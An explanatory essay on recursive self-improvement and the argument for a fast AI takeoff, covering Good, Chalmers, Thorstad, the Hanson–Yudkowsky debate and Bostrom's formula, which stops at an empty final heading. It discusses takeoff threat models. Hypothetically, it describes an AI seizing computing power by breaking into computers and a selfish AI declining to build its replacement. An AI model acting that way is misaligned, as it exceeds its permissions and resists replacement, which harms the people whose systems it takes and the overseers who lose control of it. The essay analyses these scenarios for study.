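# Recursive self-improvement: the argument for a fast AI takeoff, and the loose uses of the term

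## What does recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed the idea for decades before any system could attempt it. It is now prominent in debates about AI because the leading companies hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems, and because the process could go very fast under some conditions, though under others it would speed up AI progress a little and then fade.

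"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, two economists wrote that conflicting definitions had caused a lot of confusion, and that everyone agrees only that some kind of feedback is involved. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) tabulates the terms used in this literature since 1965. Most were used only by whoever coined them.

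### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. The network makes predictions about a huge body of examples, and a program measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. For a language model, the first stage, pretraining, mostly means predicting the next bit of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers use human ratings, worked examples and problems with checkable answers to make the model useful.

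In an ordinary conversation, what a user tells a chatbot can change its answers for the rest of the chat, but it does not change the underlying model's weights.

Developers write a scaffold (many papers call it a "harness") around the finished model. This program gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it act, look at the result and act again. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it.

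All of this requires computing power, or compute, which is used to train models, run them, and test research ideas. The last use is easy to overlook. A company with plenty of ideas and agents may still have to wait for chips to test the ideas.

Most of the work goes into finding out what to train and how. Someone has an idea, such as a new way to filter the training data. They write the code, train one small model with the change and one without, and compare the two on a set of test problems. If the change helps, they try it at a larger scale, and if it still helps, it goes into the next full training run. Other people then evaluate the finished model for ability and dangerous behavior, and somebody decides whether to release it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most past gains in efficiency to the accumulation of many small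 changes like this, with few breakthroughs among them.

AI can do part of nearly every step of AI R&D, though very unevenly. The research group Epoch AI tried to list all of the work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which has six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Its staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own coding agents by the same six phases. In January 2026 the output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company's Claude models match or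 beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

### The mechanism and its possible results

Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism, while "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "takeoff" are terms for its possible results. Writers often treat all four as synonyms.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-feeding rise in AI capability. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. RSI is supposed to cause the explosion, but it can happen without one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explicitly counts as RSI the cases where capability explodes, the cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and the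 cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

Strictly, a "singularity" is a point at which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because something that doubles every year is still finite in any given year. But suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. One year plus a half plus a quarter, continued forever, adds up to two years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something would stop the process first, and the mathematics models the growth before that point. Genewein and colleagues observe that people also use "singularity" loosely, for the outcome of any very rapid advance, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity in the strict sense.

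Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. "Fast" usually means that this takes somewhere between days and about a year, whatever the cause. A takeoff can also be gradual at the start and very fast at the end. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" but still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely".

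### A program that rewrites itself, or AI that designs its successor

In the narrow sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI edits the program it is running on. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2008 as "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory). Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that this is the original meaning. He objects to the current use of RSI for any case where AI automates some AI research, because some of the key consequences are different.

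In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps design, train and test the next system, which then takes over the same work. No single program has to alter itself. Genewein and colleagues say that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and implies nothing more philosophical. They also point out that such a loop can run through data as well as through better code and designs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play by training on games against itself while its basic design stayed fixed. A group of agents might also improve by dividing up the work, then use what it saves to support more agents and finer specialization.

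Lermen is right that the difference matters. A program that edits itself in memory might finish a round in seconds, while a loop that includes experiments and a training run takes weeks or months, uses scarce chips, and gives people chances to look at the result and stop. The claim that the broad usage is incorrect is harder to defend. The machine Good described in 1965 designed other machines, so the broad idea is older than the phrase, which Ord credits to Yudkowsky in 2001. The narrow version also faces a practical obstacle. Most of a present-day model's abilities are in its weights, which nobody can yet read and revise the way a programmer revises source code. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, but it has to train a new model to get a much better one.

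People who accept the broad sense still disagree about how much of the work AI must do. Ord says he uses the term "very inclusively", "to cover situations where humans are still doing almost all of ..." and everything from there up to AI doing all of it. Anthropic requires an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "We are not there yet."

RSI has arguably been going on in a small way since at least 2016 by Ord's definition, because researchers were then using AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, but it has not begun by Anthropic's. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how a laboratory works and still disagree about whether RSI is happening there. Ord wants to study how a loop behaves as it grows from small beginnings, while Anthropic wants to mark the point at which the loop no longer involves people.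 Neither definition implies anything about how fast AI improves.

### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who says "our AI is improving itself" could be making any of five claims, and evidence for a weak one provides little support for a stronger one.

1. AI helps people build AI. An engineer pastes a crashing training script into a chatbot and gets the corrected line back.
2. A system changes part of itself. Halfway through a job, a coding agent adds a line to its own instructions: run the tests before reporting. When the job ends, the old instructions come back.
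3. The system keeps the change for the next round. The agent saves that line to its memory file, and next week's job starts with it.
4. The changed system is better at improving. The agent rewrites the checklist it uses to hunt for its own mistakes. Of the next ten changes it tries, four help, where before it was two.
5. Each round comes faster or gains more than the last. The first useful revision takes a month, the next takes three weeks, the one after that takes two, and the gains do not shrink.

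A good deal of published work on "self-improvement" concerns changes that do not last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) used for very different aims. When a model rereads its draft and fixes an error, the improvement ends with the task. Weight adjustments that some systems make while in use may last for a session. Edits to the scaffold and weight changes from a separate training phase can accumulate indefinitely. Nearly all the papers study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, where the system gets better against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. In the open-ended kind, the system also revises the standard or the process by which it improves.

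*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI as a system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the modifications, and using the revised version for later work and later improvement. Readers can easily miss that a system could meet this definition without getting better at making improvements. Skill at a task is different from skill at producing better systems for that task, just as a brilliant player may be a poor coach.

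A direct test of the second skill is to give the old improver and the revised improver the same starting system and the same budget, and see which one gets further. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a system named MetaRSI-v1. In the second round, the revised improver gained 7.2 points and the old one gained 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The revised improver was better in that setting, which supports the fourth claim. But the gain per round shrank for both improvers, which counts against the fifth.

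In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed three levels of self-improvement, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes: self-modification, which need not improve anything; weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), which improves performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns; and strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve and starts "a potentially unbounded feedback loop". That loop may not be unbounded in practice, because the easy improvements tend to be found first and the remaining ones are harder. Suppose each round makes AI 20 percent more productive at research but makes further improvements 30 percent harder to find. Progress would then slow down even though the AI gets better at research each round.

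*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states that, in general, the loop amplifies itself only if a small gain in research ability yields enough extra research output to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. This condition depends on the balance between two rates, not on a particular level of intelligence. A modest AI working where much remains to be discovered could therefore meet it even when a far more capable AI working elsewhere does not.

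Only the fifth claim supports a fast takeoff through RSI, and only if the pattern holds for enough rounds. The other four are compatible with an intelligence explosion, steady progress, or a loop that fades out after a few rounds.

AI could also advance fast without such a loop. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating agents. They estimate that in recent years hardware performance for the same money has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The last figure means that reaching a given level of performance takes about a third of the compute it took a year earlier. The product of the three is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". People did almost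 all of the research for most of the decade behind these figures. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, though Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more capable that would make AI.

According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large enough leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement can. Rapid progress alone is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving it.

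## How did the original argument run?

The original argument takes up one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about brains. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was chiefly concerned with how brain cells work together, and expected the first machine of this kind to contain vast artificial neural circuits. Laid out in steps, the famous paragraph runs like this:

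1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

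People who quote the paragraph often leave off its ending, which adds to step 5 the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the full text). Good still favored building such a machine soon, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on it.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine would be a better designer than any person. Step 3 is the stronger claim that it could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap by adding that people built the first such machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it can build something better than the best machine they can build, and therefore better than itself. This still assumes that there is something better to build, and machine design might have a limit. In noughts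 and crosses, for example, a genius does no better against perfect play than any careful player, because the best available result is a draw.

Step 4 depends on several more assumptions. An explosion takes many rounds, so every new machine has to be able to produce a better one. The gains also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, and the gains in later rounds are 5 percent, 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. Finally, the paragraph contains nothing about how long each machine takes to design and build the next, and steps 1 to 3 would be just as true if that took a century.

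### What came before 1965

Alan Turing said in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*) and that it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). John von Neumann came closer to describing a mechanism in a 1949 lecture, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He said that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that a machine above that level could build one more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

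Good had been working towards the 1965 paragraph for years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people set a good enough machine to work designing a better one. On the same page, Good separately argued that the change would be rapid, because no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size. The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. This argument would hold even if no machine ever designed another. Good concluded that research on ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

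In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton slightly more again. People would then educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good noted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not, and that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. In that case, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

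In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and by 1965 he had moved the forecast to the end of the century. Both dates were wrong, which casts doubt on his forecasts but little doubt on the argument, since it doesn't include any dates.

### Seed AI and the origin of the phrase

Good's ultraintelligent machine starts out better than people at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed starting much lower, with a "seed AI", in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007). According to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas have been influential, a seed AI repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It could begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds.

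Yudkowsky gave the loop a more definite mechanism. He divided general intelligence into specialized, interdependent parts at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. An AI that could read and redesign its own parts would have an advantage that evolved minds lack. People have improved their tools, notation and schools for thousands of years, and each improvement made later ones easier, but their brains stayed much the same. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI gets better at many things, including writing the functions it thinks with. It then rewrites those functions, which makes it better at rewriting them again. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats growth in the system's capacity to improve as the defining feature of Yudkowsky's concept.

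The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears to come from Yudkowsky's writings. Ord dates it to 2001. Zhang and colleagues also point to Yudkowsky's work of 2001 and 2007, but they write that Yudkowsky "codified" the concept, which is a weaker claim than coining the phrase. Someone may have used it earlier in conversation. Much of the discussion in the 1990s took place on the extropians mailing list, and Muehlhauser reports that its early archive is private by agreement among the subscribers. The ambition is much older than the phrase. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes self-improving software as a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

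### Chalmers's version

Seed AI was a proposal for something to build. Chalmers went back to Good's reasoning and tried to make clear what an opponent would have to deny. In this version, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

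1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Here, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

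Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Another argument is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely.

The second premise holds if people get to AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but improving the process does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software is similarly limited, because once the copy is accurate, a more accurate one is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible. Developers make today's models by machine learning and keep getting better ones by improving the training, so this premise seems the safest of the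 three.

The third premise is Good's explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of design ability, and the best designer they can build scores 110. That designer is 10 percent better than they are, so by the thesis the best system *it* can build is at least 10 percent better than the best *they* can build, which makes 121. The next scores at least 133. In general, if the first step multiplies the score by δ, then after *n* steps

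score ≥ 100 × δⁿ

If δ is 1.1, the score passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th step. If the gains instead shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent, the thesis fails at the second step.

No agreed scale like this exists. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. The conclusion is therefore meaningful only if the measure matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

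A reader who distrusts the idea of general intelligence can apply the argument to a narrower ability, such as programming, but must then also assume that other abilities rise with it. Better programmers may well build systems better at science. It is less obvious that they would build systems better at making peace. Chalmers treats the strength of such correlations as an open question.

Chalmers also lists what could prevent an explosion. There may be no significant loop because human intelligence is already near a limit, people cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains shrink. The loop may improve one ability without improving other important ones. Defeaters in the strict sense could also stop the process. A war or accident could end the research, or resources could run out. People could lose interest or ban the work, and AI systems could decline to build successors, as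 Good's selfish machine might. Chalmers thinks unwillingness and deliberate prevention are the most likely obstacles.

It is not always clear what counts as a defeater. An AI might work out the design of a better model but have no chips to train it on. One could say that the shortage stops it from using its ability, which leaves the argument intact, or that it lacks the ability, which makes a premise false. A footnote in *The Singularity* allows for either reading. Counting more obstacles as defeaters makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes the argument predict less.

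### Thorstad's objection

Chalmers suggested that opponents would do best to attack the proportionality thesis. Twenty-six commentaries followed, and in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on it. Thorstad (2024) does so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the next step, in which AI has to keep growing more intelligent until it surpasses people by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

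Thorstad's main point is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers take the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that putting AI systems in charge would not change this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

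Early growth is also a poor guide to later growth. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad finds very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main evidence is that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet helped to produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably just as intelligent and did not design computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they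 leave the thesis with hardly any direct support in Chalmers's paper.

Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that performance rises far more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers's problem of scale therefore affects the sceptic's argument as well as the believer's.

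Thorstad also argues that a single process that cannot be sped up could hold back the whole loop, that physical limits will close off some routes, and that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence. Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and considers such growth often too slow to count as an explosion. It would be fast enough for Chalmers, who uses "soon after" to mean only within decades.

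### How much growth would be enough?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the growth does not have to last very long. Chalmers had already noted that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The remaining disagreement is about how big a jump is possible and how big a jump would matter.

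Shrinking gains can still compound into a very large increase. If the first gain is 50 percent and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (45 percent, then 40.5, and so on), the proportionality thesis is false from the second round on, yet the series levels off at about 87 times its starting point. The series that began at 10 percent and halved each time stopped at 1.21 times. Returns diminish in both series, so knowing that they diminish tells us very little about the total gain until someone measures how quickly.

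Thorstad's example from the chip industry also supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put vastly more money and people into research. Thorstad takes this as a warning, since that increase could not go on forever. But the self-improvement loop is supposed to supply more research effort, and progress can continue or even speed up if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

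*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* offers another reply. An AI could improve itself at several levels, such as hardware, learning methods and core algorithms, with around thirty sublevels in all. Returns shrink at each sublevel, but the gains may multiply. If each of thirty sublevels gave out after a 20 percent gain, the combined improvement would be a factor of about 237. But if the improved parts all have to wait for one part that has not improved, the gains don't multiply and most of the benefit is lost.

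Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have at least some of the effects of an explosion. A million copies of a very good researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would change a great deal even if none of them was a genius.

These replies show that Thorstad's objection does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but not that one is likely. That depends on numerical facts about AI research, which this kind of argument cannot determine.

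### What follows if the premises hold

Suppose people can build a system that designs AI better than they do. Suppose each gain in design ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the next system, for enough rounds, and the other abilities people care about rise along with design ability. Suppose also that no disaster, shortage, reluctance or ban interrupts the series. Then AI far more intelligent than any person will exist at some point.

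That conclusion concerns where the series ends up. The formula counts rounds and has no term for time, so the argument fits a slow takeoff just as well as a fast one. In the example with gains of 10 percent, it takes 49 rounds to reach a hundred times the human level, which is seven weeks if a round takes a day and more than 24 years if it takes six months.

Chalmers recognizes this and leaves "soon after" out of the formal proof of the third premise. Restoring it requires the additional premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain and so finish each round sooner. Whether faster hardware would shorten a round depends on how much of the round is spent thinking and how much is spent building, testing and waiting for results.

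## Why was the takeoff expected to be fast?

People who expected a takeoff to be over in days and to happen inside one company added four claims to the argument of Good and Chalmers. First, each cycle of improvement would be short, because an AI that edits its own software works at the speed of a computer. Second, each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement, so progress would not peter out. Third, the process would start abruptly, when the AI passed some threshold of ability. Fourth, the project that got there first would keep the gains to itself, whereas if they leaked out, a whole industry might advance together.

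CeSIA, a French AI safety center, illustrates the speed some people have in mind by asking readers of its textbook to imagine an AI that improves every day by as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released those two models almost three years apart.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", a word that imitates the sound of something catching fire. He meant that AI inside one project would rise far above everything else around it over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

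### Why Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts how the reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 once it had 57 layers and the control rod was far enough out. The reaction would have died away at a *k* of 0.9994. At 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

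Yudkowsky proposed asking the same thing about AI, namely how many further improvements each improvement leads to. He admitted that the analogy is inexact. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but every software improvement has to be new.

*Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives two examples with a *k* below 1. One is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time saved to look for more speedups, the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and never gets past 25.

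The other example is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules and themselves. EURISKO became champion of a war game it had never before played against a person. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful new ones, and the process stopped even though Lenat weeded out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO gained little from being able to rewrite itself because it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easy to solve, as calculus did.

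Yudkowsky never thought that self-modification was enough for a takeoff. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he wrote that most AIs would not take off, and that such a loop "can bottleneck for a billion years". *Hard Takeoff* (2008) suggests several things that would push *k* above 1.

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff was that an AI would cross a threshold when it became able to do AI research. Yudkowsky put that threshold at the ability to rewrite the standard textbook on AI, and expected "the real FOOM" to begin around there. He found some weak support for thresholds in human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. Perhaps a few last changes made the difference. But Yudkowsky conceded that it may have been a cascade instead, a long series of changes that each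 made the next possible, as farming led to trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing.

Another suggested cause is a sudden gain in hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then rents a huge amount of computing power, or takes it by breaking into badly protected computers. If 10,000 times the hardware made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, those improvements would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware. The extra hardware could push *k* from just below 1 to just above it, as an extra layer of uranium did in Fermi's pile.

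Yudkowsky also thought that the hardware of 2008 was already much better than anyone knew how to use. A brain cell fires perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor of that time ran at two billion cycles a second. If only the right software was missing, whoever developed it could run it immediately on existing computers. Many writers call this unused computing power a hardware overhang.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because moderate growth would need a law of diminishing returns that was exactly right, which he thought very unlikely. A reader objected that this is a false dichotomy. Yudkowsky had illustrated the self-improvement loop with the equation for compound interest, in which the growth rate can have any value from slow to fast. He had answered a similar objection by saying that the timescales people can keep up with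 are a narrow band in a very wide range, so a process with no special connection to people will probably fall outside it.

Contrary to Yudkowsky's answer, a takeoff should start at something like human speed. As another reader pointed out, people do all the early work of improving the AI, and the AI depends on the human economy for its parts. His answer is more persuasive for the later stages, if AI can by then do without human help.

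### One project, or the whole economy?

Hanson mostly disputed the claim that all this would happen in one place. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to work on them in private until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have ever been so far ahead. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had not become unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights achieve little without the "thousands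 of small insights" that most tools also need, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that a mouse isn't recursive enough. It makes its user slightly better at some tasks, but people still have to do nearly all the work of inventing the next tool. The outcome would have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. This reply adequately explains why Engelbart did not take over the world, but it is a weaker answer to Hanson's point about small insights. If better AI also comes from thousands of small insights, a project that isolates itself has to find them all on its own.

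Yudkowsky thought one project might manage this because programmers who understood something important about intelligence could gain a large lead over those who did not. Their AI's improvements would feed directly into its next improvements, and if it took over spare computing power, it could keep rivals from using it. According to Hanson, such a lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and small when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they buy what they need from one another. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread much more evenly than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life.

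*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds the condition that self-improvement leads to a single dominant AI only if it is the fastest way to improve. If an AI could get ahead sooner by buying or copying other people's advances, it would do that, and so would its rivals.

Hanson also expected growth to speed up sharply. He divided human history into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the world's output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and came to double about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson expected another such change within a century or so. It would take about five years, and afterwards the world economy would double every few weeks or less.

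As *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* sets out, the forecast assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones in how sharp it is, how much growth comes before it, and how much faster growth becomes. The last assumption greatly affects the forecast. The doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, a factor of 60, and another fall by that factor would bring it down to three months. In *Flexible Law Wins*, doubling times fall by a factor of more than 150 at each change, which would bring the next one down to about five weeks.

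Yudkowsky objected that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class already assumes most of the conclusion. Farming changed the number of people thinking, he argued, whereas this AI would change the thing it thinks with. Hanson answered by testing Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the process of improvement itself matter most, the great accelerations in history should coincide with the arrival of things like sex, writing and science. Hanson judged that perhaps two of the five main events in the early fossil record fit, and that writing did not cause farming. Yudkowsky replied that population and output are a poor guide to how fast useful knowledge builds up. That is probably true, but it also makes his theory harder to test. Neither had much evidence, since Hanson was extrapolating from a handful of cases and, on Yudkowsky's own view, there has never been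 a comparable one.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, but five years later he asked for some mathematical analysis of it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. It asks how much better an AI gets at thinking when it spends a certain amount of thinking on improving itself, and whether the next gain is larger or smaller when the AI puts the first one back into the same work.

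He proposed that everyone in the debate write down a return-on-investment curve showing how much extra ability they think each extra unit of effort produces. People could then check the curves against the past and reject those that do not fit. The evidence he considered includes the improvement of chess programs and the evolution of the human brain.

Evidence from the evolution of the brain is hard to interpret. Announcing the report on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that the growth of our ancestors' brains is better evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful than of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if brains kept growing, the benefit of adding more must have been rising, presumably because evolution was also improving the wiring. For AI, that would mean that better software increases the value of extra hardware. MIRI, the institute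 that published the report, called all this an open problem, and the report does not settle which curve is right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into one line in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into improving the system, with skilled effort counting for more. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to get one unit of progress. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where most of it comes from the AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to this part of the book. After that, each gain in the AI's intelligence also increases the effort going into improving it, which creates a feedback loop.

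Suppose that at the crossover the AI's intelligence is 1 and that optimization power is always equal to its intelligence. Recalcitrance also starts at 1, with time in years. How long the AI takes to become a hundred times as intelligent depends on what recalcitrance does next:

| Recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence | Time to go from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1 ÷ intelligence) | Faster than exponential | Just under 1 year |
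| Stays at 1 | Exponential | 4.6 years |
| Rises in step with intelligence | The same amount every year | 99 years |

All three start out growing at the same rate, so an observer at the crossover could not tell them apart. In the top row, intelligence would reach infinity after one year if nothing intervened. A takeoff in days also requires recalcitrance to be very low. If recalcitrance stayed at 0.01, intelligence would take 17 days to go from 1 to 100.

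A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) defends a view close to the bottom row, arguing that returns in machine design probably diminish as they do in chess. If the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, an AI that improves itself forever still gets better at barely more than a constant pace.

Bostrom's formula can't be used to determine which of these cases will occur. Recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress, so the formula is true no matter what happens. It is useful because it separates how much effort AI will add from how quickly the work gets harder, two questions that people often argue about at once.

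### Christiano: weaker AI comes first

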